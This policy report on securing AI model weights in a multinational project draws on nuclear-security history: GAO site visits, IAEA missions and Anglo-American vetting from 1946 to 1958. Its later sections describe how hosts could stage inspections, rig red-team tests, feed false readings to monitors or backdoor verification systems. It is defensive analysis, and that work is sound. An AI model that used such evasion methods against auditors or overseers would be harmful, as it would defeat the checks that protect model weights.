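| Site did not meet them | 21 visits (38%) |
| Result unknown | 7 visits (13%) |
| Time until a team returned to a site that failed | Five years or longer in 13 of 21 cases |
| Countries with Category I material visited at least every five years, the official goal | 2 met the goal, 21 did not |
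| Sites recorded as having received Category I HEU but never visited | 12 |
| Further unvisited sites that would keep Category I material | 4 |

The 49% is a share of visits and a poor estimate of the pass rate across all foreign sites. The teams gave priority to sites with the most dangerous material and to those with known problems, which probably lowered the figure. They also did not visit at least 16 important sites, and nobody knows how those would have scored. Still, every host was a partner that the United States had chosen to supply, and the guidelines were much less strict than SL4 or SL5.

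The quality of the visits varied. Staff at one site described theirs as a "tour" and received no written findings. In another country, a team recommended perimeter fences, sensors, cameras and vehicle barriers. GAO's auditors later visited and saw an armed guard, a 12-foot fence under construction and motion detectors around the complex. The host did not let them into the building that held the material.

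Some hosts resisted. A site supervisor in one country objected that security was a matter of national sovereignty and that the guidelines were open to interpretation. For nine years, another country refused American help with security at a research reactor, and the dispute ended only when all the highly enriched uranium had left the country.

Rich countries did not always guard nuclear material better than poor ones. Officials at the US National Security Council named three high-income countries with possible weaknesses, and records of visits to those countries raised similar concerns. US policy was to advise wealthy partners and let them pay for the security work, so a rich country joining a shared AI project might also receive less scrutiny than a poor one.

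### Why the agreements still lack a right of access

GAO recommended that the State Department seek a right of access in new and renewed agreements. All three civilian agencies objected that the right was unnecessary and that asking for it could harm sensitive relationships. The Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission added that partners might demand the same access to American sites. The State Department also said its teams had gained access to every site they had asked to visit. GAO replied that the teams had reached many sites late or not at all, and noted that India had recently accepted a stronger access provision in a document accompanying its agreement.

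GAO recorded in its follow-up that by August 2015 the State Department had not acted on the recommendation because it did not believe that partners would agree. The new agreements that GAO checked did not contain the right, and Congress had not required it by September 2016.

The visits improved. The Energy Department adopted a method for ranking sites in 2012, and the agencies set out to visit every country with Category I material within five years. GAO closed its recommendations on visits as implemented, but the agencies had visited sites only to the extent that hosts allowed. In September 2015, *Fed Agencies Fail To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015) reported another GAO finding, that no team had visited 11 foreign sites in more than 20 years. Together, these sites held over 3,500 kilograms of American HEU. The Energy Department blamed technical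 concerns and political problems, including access to key sites, so a programme that visits every country on its list can still miss the most important sites.

Founding members of a joint project would be in a stronger position to ask for inspections than the State Department, because an entrant that has not yet received any weights has a reason to accept them. The State Department would have had to ask existing partners for a new concession. The founders would probably have to open their own sites to inspection in return, and the American agencies' objection suggests that some founders would find this harder than the entrants would.

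### The IAEA's advisory missions

The IAEA also sends experts to review physical security, through its International Physical Protection Advisory Service. It takes the position that security within a state is entirely that state's responsibility, so a mission goes ahead only if the state asks for one. IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025) explains how the service works:

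1. The state chooses among five modules: national law and regulation, nuclear facilities, transport, the security of other radioactive material, and computer security. The IAEA is developing a sixth on accounting for nuclear material.
2. The IAEA assembles a team of experts from several countries.
3. The team studies the state's rules, visits sites and compares both with international agreements and the IAEA's published guidance. That guidance also deals with insiders, for example through checks on the trustworthiness of staff and rules that two people must be present in sensitive areas.
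4. The team gives the state its recommendations in confidence. The state decides whether to act on them and whether to invite a follow-up mission.

The IAEA normally announces that a mission has taken place, but other governments see the findings only if the host agrees. The agency also keeps a database of more than 500 good practices from past missions, included with the hosts' permission. Only officials named by their governments can search it. Because the database covers what hosts did well, a foreign government could not use it to find out whether a particular site was weak.

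The service ran its first missions in 1996, in Bulgaria and Slovenia, and its hundredth in 2023, in Zambia. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) counts five more between July 2024 and June 2025, for a total of at least 105. More than 60 countries have hosted a mission, so the average host has had fewer than two in almost 30 years.

States do not treat inviting a mission as an admission of weakness. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have all hosted missions, and the American one included a reactor facility at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The IAEA even had its own laboratories reviewed. States are probably more willing to host missions because the findings are secret and there is no pass mark, so they can show experts their weak points without risking their fuel supply.

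The same features make these missions unsuitable as a test for entry. An entrant could invite a team, receive a damning report and tell the founding members only that the mission had taken place. If the founders demanded the report, the entrant would have reason to hide problems from the experts. A joint project could avoid this by having one team help the entrant find its weaknesses in a confidential review, and a different team decide in a formal audit several years later whether it had fixed them.

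States accept much more intrusive inspection of their nuclear material than of how they guard it. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. These checks are part of safeguards, which mainly detect whether a government is diverting material from peaceful to military use and do not establish whether thieves could get in. In a joint project, safeguards correspond to checks on whether an entrant can be trusted, while the advisory missions correspond to checks on its security.

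### Material that can be counted

Safeguards inspectors compare the amount of nuclear material a store should hold with the amount they find. If a store starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20 and ships 15, it should hold 105. If inspectors find 102, the missing three kilograms need an explanation. The same check would not detect a theft of model weights, because the original file would still be there.

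Even nuclear material cannot always be fully accounted for. A plant that handled 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% could lose up to 10 kilograms, five times the Category I threshold, without a clear warning. In 1993 American agencies tried to locate an estimated 17,500 kilograms of exported HEU and could verify the location of only 1,160, less than 7%. They could not show where the rest was, though it was not necessarily missing. The agencies had no right to regular reports and seldom used their right to ask about the material. IAEA inspections could not provide the missing information, because inspectors keep each state's figures confidential and do not record which country supplied the material.

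This weakens the Energy Department's main evidence of success. Its officials told GAO that nobody had stolen American material from a foreign site since the 1970s, when two fuel rods of low-enriched uranium disappeared. GAO answered that reported thefts are a poor measure when the supplier's inventory is incomplete.

However, the Energy Department could still repair its records, because uranium that nobody has moved can be weighed years later. It published a first inventory of American HEU abroad in 2013, two decades after the failed count, and by 2017 it had begun to reconcile the figures for plutonium.

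Inspectors also need access. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) told its board that it had stopped all field verification in Iran in February because of the war, and had since resumed it only at the Bushehr power plant. The sites it could not inspect included Isfahan, where Iran had stored near-bomb-grade uranium, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* (2026). Inspectors who returned after such a gap could still weigh the uranium, but an inventory of model weights would not show whether someone had copied them in the meantime.

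Some researchers would count chips instead. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares an AI chip to a centrifuge that enriches uranium. But it warns that chips are harder to detect at borders because they are not radioactive, and that the release of weights has no obvious nuclear parallel. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an "IAEA for AI" would copy the agency's form without the physical measurements that make its findings credible, unless its designers solved this problem. Counting chips could limit what a member does with a model, but it would not reveal whether a spy had taken the weights, because the thief would run them on chips elsewhere.

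The comparison works better for physical security, because inspectors can check fences, locks and vetting at a data centre as they do at a nuclear site, without counting anything. But if guards at a nuclear site miss a theft, the next stock-taking may reveal it. A data centre has no such second check, so audits of its defences would have to be stricter and more frequent than the visits GAO reviewed.

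One advantage of weights over nuclear material is that they can be encrypted for transport. More than half of the material thefts reported to the IAEA happened during transport (American Nuclear Society, *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*, 2026). A thief who intercepted an encrypted disk couldn't use the weights without the key, and the founding members could wait to send the key until the disk had arrived at an inspected site.

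### Material that can go home

A supplier that loses confidence in a site can sometimes remove the nuclear material. By 2011 an American programme had brought back more than 1,240 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) from 24 partners. Between April 2009 and December 2013, the US Energy Department removed or disposed of over 1,600 kilograms of HEU and plutonium worldwide, a third more than its target, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015).

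Those removals depended on the hosts' consent. As of 2011 the United States had never used its right to demand material back. About 12,400 of the 17,500 kilograms of exported HEU were also ineligible for return, mostly because the United States had no approved way to deal with that type of fuel. Officials considered this material adequately protected or still in use.

Once uranium has been removed, the host state no longer has it, but a state that returns a disk of weights may have kept a copy. Secret weapon designs, which the United States has shared with Britain, are more like weights, because the recipient can return the papers and keep what it learned.

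Nuclear fuel also runs out, so a state that wants more has to apply for another export licence. American agencies have used these applications to get their inspection teams into the sites. GAO found two cases since 2000 in which a team inspected a site after the country applied for highly enriched uranium. The agencies later did the same with requests for low-enriched uranium. An entrant with a full copy of the weights would have no reason to apply again unless it wanted a newer model, so the founding members need a written right of access before they hand over the first model.

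## Britain's return to American nuclear secrets, 1946 to 1958

Britain worked with the United States on the first atomic bombs, lost access to American nuclear secrets in 1946 and regained it in 1958, on broader terms than any other ally has received. For much of those 12 years, British officials believed they were excluded because of poor security. In the early 1950s they changed how Britain vetted its staff, partly to satisfy the Americans, who still withheld weapon designs for another six years.

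### From partner to outsider

Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, notes that Britain was the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb, in 1941. President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and were unenthusiastic. A year later the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project, Britain couldn't spare the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and the Americans had become reluctant to collaborate. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 let British scientists join the project. It also barred each country from using the bomb against an enemy without the other's consent.

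According to Arneson's State Department memo, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, the agreement promised full exchange between scientists working on the same part of the research but left the design of large plants to case-by-case arrangements. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war until both sides chose to end it, but Roosevelt told nobody in his government. In November 1945 his successor, Truman, signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation", then told the British that he had understood this to cover only basic science.

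Congress ended the partnership with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act. An early draft allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. During the debate, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the authorities later jailed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the Manhattan Project's Montreal laboratory. The bill's "Dissemination of Information" section became "Control of Information", and the final law made some disclosures punishable by death. Congress did not know about Roosevelt's secret promise when it passed the act. A state in a joint AI project could lose access the same way if it relied on one leader's secret promise.

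Britain secretly began its own weapons programme in January 1947. A temporary deal gave Britain and the United States half each of the new uranium ore, so British stocks were growing far beyond current needs while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 the two countries and Canada agreed the *modus vivendi*, which gave the United States most of the uranium and ended Britain's say over the use of the bomb. In return, Britain got technical information in nine agreed areas, but no weapon designs. When it asked for full collaboration in 1949, the Americans already had the concessions they wanted. A state seeking model weights that controls something scarce, such as chip-making machines, should therefore be wary of giving it up before it has secured access.

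### Fuchs and the stalled talks

Before 1950, American objections to sharing nuclear secrets with Britain concerned its location as much as espionage. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, reports that in 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw no military reason to share more. If Washington did share weapon secrets, they wanted Britain to keep no bomb material or production plants on its home islands, which were more exposed to Soviet attack. An American plan of March 1949 would have put most large plants in the United States and Canada, and kept bomb components in Britain only to the extent that joint war plans required.

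Some Americans also feared that secrets given to Britain might reach Moscow. A British representative replied that his government had invited the Americans more than once to come and review its security, but they had not yet accepted.

The arrest of Klaus Fuchs in February 1950 made those fears much harder to dismiss. *What's the Context* (2020), an article by British government historians, recounts that Fuchs had fled Nazi Germany, received a British security clearance in 1941 and joined the Manhattan Project in 1943. Intercepted signals identified him as a Soviet spy while he was working at Harwell, Britain's nuclear research centre. He had given the Soviet Union material on fission and hydrogen bombs, much of it from Los Alamos. A court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, and the three governments suspended their talks.

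American officials had also been careless with Fuchs. In a note of 3 February 1950 (Truman Library, 1950), Secretary of State Dean Acheson recorded a colleague's report that when Fuchs returned to the United States in 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission admitted him to meetings on the basis of letters he brought with him, without using the regular security channels or telling the FBI. In a joint project, a founding member would need to do its own checks on an entrant's visiting staff, however well the entrant had vetted them.

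Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had worked with both May and Fuchs, disappeared to the Soviet Union in October 1950. Donald Maclean, who had handled Britain's atomic energy affairs as a diplomat in Washington from 1944 to 1948, defected in 1951.

In September 1951 the British foreign secretary, Herbert Morrison, asked Acheson to seek a change in the McMahon Act. According to Jessup's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Acheson replied that the administration had twice been on the verge of seeking one, but the Fuchs case had stopped the first attempt and the Pontecorvo case the second. He may have exaggerated the effect of the spy cases, since blaming them was more tactful than telling an ally that the Pentagon opposed its bomb. Brown thinks a joint programme was unlikely even before the Fuchs case. But the talks did stop when the British arrested Fuchs, so a security failure could at least halt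 negotiations that were already difficult.

### How Britain changed its vetting

Until then, Britain had relied on negative vetting. Officials checked a person's name against security records and asked further questions only if they found something (Holmes, 2016, *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958*). Positive vetting means looking into a person's background even when the records are clean.

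In April 1950, two months after Fuchs's arrest, a committee of ministers and officials proposed positive checks for senior civil servants and scientists. It could not extend even the existing checks to everyone, because the Security Service, MI5, could vet at most 2,500 people a week. Departments had proposed to cover headquarters and outlying sites with about 390,000 staff, which would have taken about three years.

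A British vetting plan of October 1950 covered only about 700 posts, mainly those whose holders knew the whole of a vital secret, as Klaus Fuchs had. It left out more than 90% of the atomic workforce. The police would question friends and relatives without telling the person being vetted. The planners called the FBI's system, which used long personal forms and open police enquiries, "repugnant to British thinking".

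Within a year, the government had accepted much of what it had earlier rejected. At a 1951 conference on atomic security with the United States and Canada, the British delegates themselves proposed that nobody should see classified atomic information without passing an open enquiry into their loyalty, character and background. The checks would cover even people who knew little of value, and would include direct questions about membership of communist organisations. The committee approved the proposal in August 1951. Churchill's government, which took office that October, introduced positive vetting across the civil service.

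A separate group from the United States, Britain and France worked on common standards for other classified information. The Tripartite Security Working Group (1952) describes how positive vetting worked for Britain's most sensitive posts. The candidate completed a questionnaire, the department wrote to two referees, and officials studied the candidate's personnel records. Investigators made enquiries in person in only a minority of cases.

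The three governments agreed on minimum standards in June 1951. In late 1952 their representatives spent several weeks visiting one another's security agencies, military sites and aircraft factories to see how each country applied the standards. The visitors relied heavily on what their hosts told them, as inspectors of allies do today.

The governments used different means to meet the same standard. France had no law that allowed it to dismiss officials for their political opinions, so its prime minister told ministers to keep suspected subversives away from secrets. A joint AI project would face the same problem, because an entrant's constitution may forbid the staff-vetting procedure that a founding member uses.

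### How far American pressure caused the change

British officials stated their motives plainly in private. In a report of August 1951, which Holmes quotes, a committee wrote that Britain wanted American atomic secrets and would not get them unless Congress changed the McMahon Act. The committee considered the direct question about communism essential to winning American cooperation. A Treasury official told ministers that the delegates had made their proposal hoping to ease American doubts about British security. But a month later Morrison, a senior minister, told Acheson he doubted that making workers sign forms about communism was useful.

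However, Britain had begun to tighten its vetting before the 1951 conference. The Canadian spy ring, the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the Fuchs case had all alarmed the government, which drew up the plans of April and October 1950 itself. Gerth (2023), in *Anti-Communism in Britain During the Early Cold War*, argues that British politicians, many of them in the Labour Party, were the main force behind the country's anti-communist measures, and that American influence contributed.

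Britain would therefore probably have adopted some form of positive vetting anyway. American pressure made the policy public, extended it to everyone with access to classified atomic information and added the question about communism. The two influences are hard to separate more precisely because the Fuchs case alarmed both governments at once.

The August 1951 report also warned, correctly, that Britain might make all these changes and still not get the secrets. Gordon Dean, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, later told its scientific advisers that Britain was fully investigating new applicants and had agreed to do the same for existing staff. He still expected exchanges with Britain to be very difficult in the atmosphere of the time.

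### What the 1958 law required

Britain regained access in stages, some of which resemble the tiers of a joint AI project.

| Year | What the United States was willing to share |
|---|---|
| 1951 | Some information on reactors and nuclear materials, but nothing on weapon design |
| 1954 | Facts needed for planning and training, such as the size, weight and effects of weapons |
| 1957 | American bombs for British aircraft, which American staff would guard on British bases |
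| 1958 | Weapon designs, a submarine reactor and its fuel |

The 1957 arrangement is similar to encrypted hosting, since the bombs were on British soil but the Americans controlled access to them. The 1958 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act allowed something closer to a full copy. Before the United States could share weapon designs with another state, several conditions had to hold:

- The state had made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons of its own.
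- It needed the information to improve its ability to design, develop or make them.
- It was making a substantial contribution to the common defence.
- The president had found that sharing would help American security and would not create an unreasonable risk.
- The state had guaranteed to maintain agreed security standards and to pass nothing on without permission.

Congress also had time to block any agreement before it took effect.

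The congressional committee in charge of atomic energy held that a state had made substantial progress only if it could make a variety of weapons on its own, with working laboratories, factories and a test site. Theoretical knowledge or a few test explosions would not be enough. In 1958 Britain was the only ally that could meet this standard. Canada had taken part in the same talks on atomic security, but it had no weapons programme, so it could not have qualified however well it vetted its staff.

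Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and it took effect a month later. Each promised to keep its security standards at least as high as those they had already agreed. The agreement itself did not make access depend on passing an inspection.

Under the 1958 agreement, the two countries exchanged weapon designs, and Britain bought a reactor for its first nuclear submarine. An amendment in 1959 let them exchange nuclear materials too. Between 1962 and 1991, Britain carried out 24 nuclear tests at the American site in Nevada. A British interviewee in WGBH's *McMahon Act and the Sharing of Nuclear Information* points out that the Americans also benefited, because they could compare their weapons research with independent British work.

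### Why Washington changed its mind

The main evidence that better vetting helped Britain regain access is that spy scandals had interrupted earlier talks, before vetting improved. Congress was unlikely to share weapon designs with a country that seemed unable to keep them secret. No comparable scandal interrupted the negotiations of 1957 and 1958. But the main vetting reforms were in place by 1952, so they can't explain why Britain had to wait until 1958.

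Britain's own weapons better explain why it received more than other allies. The longer its programme continued, the less the McMahon Act protected, because British scientists were discovering the same secrets for themselves. When Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, an American journalist quoted in the Press Association's *Sharing Atom Secrets* expected Britain to offer an exchange on very different terms. But the United States exploded a far more powerful thermonuclear device a month later, and Churchill's appeals to Washington brought few practical benefits.

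In October 1957, President Eisenhower promised to seek closer nuclear collaboration with Britain and other friendly countries. Britain's first successful thermonuclear test came in November, too late to explain that decision, though earlier British tests that year may have led American officials to expect a success. The November test probably helped persuade Congress that Britain had made substantial progress, and it gave Britain more to offer in an exchange.

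The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957 best explains the timing. It suggested that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles and made Americans feel vulnerable. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, a wartime friend of Eisenhower's, wrote to him proposing that the two countries pool their efforts. By the end of the month, without any sudden improvement in British security, the two leaders had met in Washington and Eisenhower had made his promise.

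Politics had also worked against Britain a year earlier. In 1956 the British and American air forces were discussing shared targeting plans, and the two countries had tentatively agreed to base American missiles in Britain. Negotiations stopped when Britain and France attacked Egypt during the Suez crisis, which the United States opposed. They resumed early in 1957, again without any obvious change in British security.

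Lewis Strauss's career shows how far the terms had moved. In 1949, as a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, he wanted to withhold weapon data until Britain agreed not to stockpile bombs. By 1957, when he chaired the commission, Britain had a stockpile. He happened to pass through London that autumn, and the British briefed him before Macmillan's visit to Washington, successfully in Brown's view.

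Security therefore seems to have been necessary for Britain's readmission but far from sufficient, and even its necessity is uncertain. Spy scandals stopped talks in the early 1950s, but this does not prove that Washington measured British security in 1958 and found it good enough. A single case also can't show whether Britain would have been readmitted if it had built the same weapons but kept its old vetting system.

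This is a reason for a joint AI project to separate meeting its security standards from being promised admission. Britain changed its vetting without any assurance of a reward, and could do so fairly cheaply. An entrant that had to build shielded data centres without such an assurance would risk much more.

The founding members should also be careful about copying the test of substantial progress. The test limits the danger of sharing, because a state that can already build the weapon learns less dangerous knowledge from a partner, and a thief who could steal that state's own designs gains less from stealing the partner's. But it also rewards states for building weapons outside the partnership. Applied to AI, it would require a state to train its own frontier model before receiving the project's, which would create another set of weights to steal and exclude most of the states that wanted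 to join.

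## How a state's defences against spies and insiders could be audited

When British, French and American officials visited one another's secret sites in 1952, they relied heavily on what their hosts told them. A joint project needs better evidence before it hands over model weights, because a state that wants the weights has a reason to make its defences look stronger than they are.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), also published by RAND, compares seven American regimes that make organisations follow security rules, in fields such as nuclear power, health care and card payments. It gives useful evidence about which checks uncover failures, but it cannot show which regime produces the best security because too little performance data is public. The regimes also operate within one country, whose courts can punish a company for lying to an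 auditor. A joint project would have no such power over a government.

### Documents and buildings

An auditor would normally start by reviewing the entrant's secrecy laws, site plans, risk assessments and incident records. These papers show whether the state understands the standard and has put somebody in charge of each part. They are also the easiest evidence to stage, because a state can write excellent rules and ignore them.

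The US Defense Department once let contractors certify their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. When its auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors that lacked multi-factor logins and protected sensitive information poorly. Health regulators found similar problems when they began auditing organisations that had assessed themselves. Mitch and colleagues conclude that even well-intentioned organisations may fall short without independent checks, so a state's own report on its defences can be wrong even when it is honest.

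A site inspection shows whether the walls, guards and shielded rooms exist, and whether staff follow the plan on the day of the visit. A host that knows the date can bring in extra guards and coach its staff. A host can also show inspectors a well-guarded site while it runs a second copy of the weights in a building it never declared. Visits at short notice make coaching harder but don't help inspectors find the undeclared building.

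RAND's rules for SL4 also complicate audits by keeping third parties out of the installation that holds the weights. Inspectors could do their most thorough work before the weights arrive, while they can still open cable ducts, examine the chips and look inside the walls. They could then seal the equipment and, after delivery, check the seals and the outer areas. They would enter the core only when the host had removed the weights for maintenance.

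### Vetting checks and insider exercises

To check staff vetting, an auditor can pick names at random from the access list, read their files and repeat some of the enquiries. This shows whether the vetting service follows its own procedure. A state could defeat the check by leaving its intelligence officers off the list or tidying the files beforehand. A sample can also miss rare failures. If one of 200 people with access was wrongly cleared, a sample of 20 files has only a 10% chance of including that person. Even if it does, the file may look clean, as Herman Simm's did in Estonia.

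Founding members could also run the names through their own intelligence databases. Mitch and colleagues suggest that an American agency do this for AI companies and return only a pass or fail for each type of risk. A programme that checked people seeking access to chemical plants against a terrorism watchlist found at least ten with suspected links to terrorism. But these checks can catch only people whom an agency already suspects, and an entrant may not want to send a foreign intelligence service a list of everyone worth recruiting as a spy.

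Insider-threat exercises test how people behave. Auditors might ask a real employee to copy a dummy file, bring in a phone or persuade a colleague to approve a transfer without looking at it. Somebody posing as a foreign agent could offer a guard money. These exercises show whether the technical limits hold and whether staff report suspicious behaviour, which several of Jack Teixeira's colleagues failed to do. A host can spoil an exercise by warning the staff or choosing a reliable employee to take part, so the auditors would have to choose the person and the date. The fake bribe also creates a security risk, because an auditor who learns which guard would take money knows whom to bribe later.

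### Red-teaming

A red team attacks the site through its networks, staff and building. The result shows whether one team, with particular tools and permissions, could reach the weights. A state can rig the test in advance by giving the team too little time or forbidding the attacks most likely to work.

Gekker and colleagues report that organisations frequently do both. They want top-tier tests to have a written specification covering the person-years of expert work, the budget and the permitted tactics, including malware, deception of staff and physical break-ins. It should also set out when the testers may work without the defenders' knowledge, since guards are more alert when they expect an attack. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests and could profit from tougher specifications. RAND had independent reviewers check for this kind of bias.

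Commercial tests typically last two or three months, according to Mitch and colleagues, whereas the American cybersecurity agency CISA spent eight months testing one federal agency. Longer tests can find weaknesses that short ones miss, because a patient attacker can wait for someone to make a mistake.

The team also needs skills that are rarely found together. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that ordinary red teams typically lack expertise in attacking machine learning systems, while specialists in those systems may lack the tradecraft of a state's spies. It recommends that the American government fund regular exercises at AI companies, starting with one or two that volunteer.

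### Monitoring and whistleblowers

Automated monitoring can show every day whether the machines run approved software and whether the limits on outgoing data hold. But a host that controls the sensors could feed them false readings or replay old ones. Monitoring can also fail without tampering. Mitch and colleagues cite research in which some of the scanners that check companies handling payment cards missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

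Monitoring from abroad also needs a connection out of the building, and a secure site should have as few of those as possible. A feed of one kilobyte a second would send out about 32 gigabytes a year, nearly two-thirds of the 50 gigabytes that RAND's suggested SL4 limit allows for a one-terabyte model.

Inspectors who work at the site full-time would not need such a feed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two at every operating American reactor, and Gekker and colleagues propose its programme as a model for AI companies. A resident inspector can notice a change of routine that a visitor would miss. But in a foreign state, the host's intelligence service would have years to befriend, bug or recruit that inspector.

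Staff know what happens when the auditors are away, and a confidential whistleblowing channel would let them report a hidden copy of the weights, a forged log or a staged inspection. Mitch and colleagues sketch a scheme for AI companies in which employees report directly to the regulator and the law forbids retaliation. At a state's secret installation, the same report might be a crime, so the entrant would have to exempt reports to the project from its secrecy laws. Even then, an absence of complaints would be weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because employees may be too frightened to report. A hostile host could also plant false complaints until the auditors stopped believing real ones.

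### Why a clean record proves little

A thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place, so an undetected theft looks the same as no theft. The value of a clean record therefore depends on what share of thefts the state would notice.

If 20 of 100 similar sites have their weights stolen in a year and the hosts notice one theft in ten, two sites report a theft and 98 report a clean year. Of those 98, 18 have had their weights stolen, so a clean record lowers the estimated risk only from 20% to about 18%. If the hosts notice nine thefts in ten, 82 sites report a clean year and two of them have had their weights stolen, so a clean record lowers the estimated risk to about 2%.

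Auditors can stage thefts of a dummy file to estimate how often a state would detect real ones. A state that caught 18 out of 20 staged thefts would deserve more trust than one with no known thefts that had never been tested this way. The result would apply only to the methods the auditors used, and a more skilled thief might leave fewer traces.

### How many failed attacks amount to a pass

A red team that fails to get in may simply have been unlucky. If each attack has the same chance *p* of success, and the attacks are independent, a site survives *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

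*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten attacks the bound is about 26%, because a site that a thief could rob in 26% of attempts would still withstand all ten about one time in twenty.

| Attacks, none successful | 95% upper bound on the chance of success | Time needed at eight months each, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 7 years |
| 30 | 10% | 20 years |
| 59 | 5% | 39 years |
| 299 | 1% | 199 years |

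Several teams could work at once, but they might get in one another's way or alert the guards. Even a 5% chance that an attack succeeds is worrying for a site that many states want to steal from. If it faced five independent attempts in a year, it would have about a 23% chance of losing the weights.

Such a test would also fail many good sites. If a project required all 59 attacks to fail, it would turn away about 45% of entrants whose true chance of being breached is 1% per attack. If it instead allowed one success in 30 attacks, the upper bound on the chance of a breach per attack would rise from 10% to 15%.

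The attacks are seldom independent in practice. If the same team makes all ten attempts with the same tools, the tenth adds little evidence. AI agents could make network attacks cheap enough to run hundreds of them, but Gekker and colleagues warn, in a discussion of agents that check one another's work, that agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots. Repairs also complicate the count, because fixing a flaw makes the site slightly different from the one earlier teams attacked.

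Testing each layer of defence separately, as RAND recommends, gives more information for the same effort. If forty attacks on a whole site fail, the upper bound on an attack's chance of success is about 7%. If auditors instead make ten attacks on each of four layers and all forty fail, the bound for each layer is 26%, and the chance of getting through all four is at most 0.26⁴, or about 0.5%. That figure holds only if the layers fail independently, so auditors would have to look for shared weaknesses as carefully as they tested the layers.

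These bounds don't apply to attackers more capable than the red team. If a team with the skills of a criminal gang fails thirty times, a major intelligence service might still succeed.

### Who could play the strongest attacker

The strongest attackers in RAND's classification, OC5, can spend up to $1 billion on one operation, so 59 full-scale tests would cost up to $59 billion. Gekker and colleagues think commercial teams can generally imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, but no commercial service can fully simulate OC5. Few organisations besides the top intelligence services could do so.

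Gekker and colleagues suggest giving a weaker team a head start, which could include an employee's login, full plans of the system, entry to the building and network access that stands in for an unknown software flaw. The team then starts where an OC5 attacker might get to alone, which makes the test affordable. But the test covers only the remaining defences, and somebody has to decide which advantages are realistic. Government red teams are better placed to judge this because some of them use classified intelligence about foreign attackers. Mitch and colleagues note that American teams are already short of staff and in high demand.

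Even an intelligence service that could simulate a full OC5 attack would probably withhold some of its best tools. Those tools work because defenders don't know about them, and using them against an entrant's site could reveal them to the entrant. The site might therefore pass a test it would have failed if the service had used them.

### When the auditor is also a potential spy

An intelligence service that audits an entrant learns where the building is vulnerable, which staff are careless and which flaws remain unrepaired. Its report would help anyone trying to steal the weights. A founding member that already has the weights has little reason to steal them, but it may want to read the entrant's queries or get into the military site around the data centre. It could leave a flaw out of the report to exploit later, and the entrant would have no way of knowing.

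*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern that inspectors who visit a data centre only to confirm how much computing power it has could also learn about weaknesses in the hardware and the types of security system installed.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) found that giving outside evaluators deeper access to a company's models allows more rigorous tests but carries greater security risks, including exploitation by state-sponsored actors. The paper also lists stolen logins and access that continues after the evaluation ends. Google supported the work, which drew on consultations with 39 experts and covered only private evaluators. An entrant would have more to fear from a government's inspectors, who may be required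 by law to report to an intelligence service.

### Limiting what the auditor learns

An inspection team drawn from several member states would make it harder for one government to plant a device or suppress a finding. But more governments would then hold the findings, and a spy could steal them from any one of those governments. The project could have each government's inspectors examine a different layer of the defences, so that none of them saw the defences in full, but then nobody would see how weaknesses in two layers combined.

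A neutral state or an international agency would have less motive to spy, but it would also have fewer people able to imitate an OC5 attacker, and its archive of every member's weaknesses would make it a very attractive target. Gekker and colleagues recommend rotating the assessors, separating audits from advice and keeping funders from influencing the results, but these rules do more to prevent lenient audits than to stop auditors from betraying the states they inspect.

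The auditors could give their findings to the entrant alone and tell the other members only whether it passed. This would hide the entrant's weaknesses from the other members, though not from the auditors, but it would also leave those members unable to judge how hard the test was. It would be better to also tell them the grade of attacker, the number of attempts, the permitted tactics and the date, which wouldn't help a thief much. The working papers could stay at the entrant's site in a safe that needs a key from each side.

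Bucknall and colleagues propose research into methods that would let outsiders verify security measures without access to the weights, citing nuclear safeguards inspections as a precedent. Such an audit could include a red team trying to steal a dummy file as large as the model, and a chip signing a statement of which program it is running. These methods protect the model's owner, but the auditors still see the entrant's building and meet its staff.

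The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 is a closer precedent for that problem, although the United States and Russia have since left it. Members could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, using only approved sensors with a fixed maximum resolution. The host could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. An entrant could similarly lend the inspectors cameras and computers, or examine the ones they brought.

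Bucknall and colleagues warn that a state helping to develop a verification system could hide a backdoor in it and later use the backdoor to fake compliance. They suggest developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

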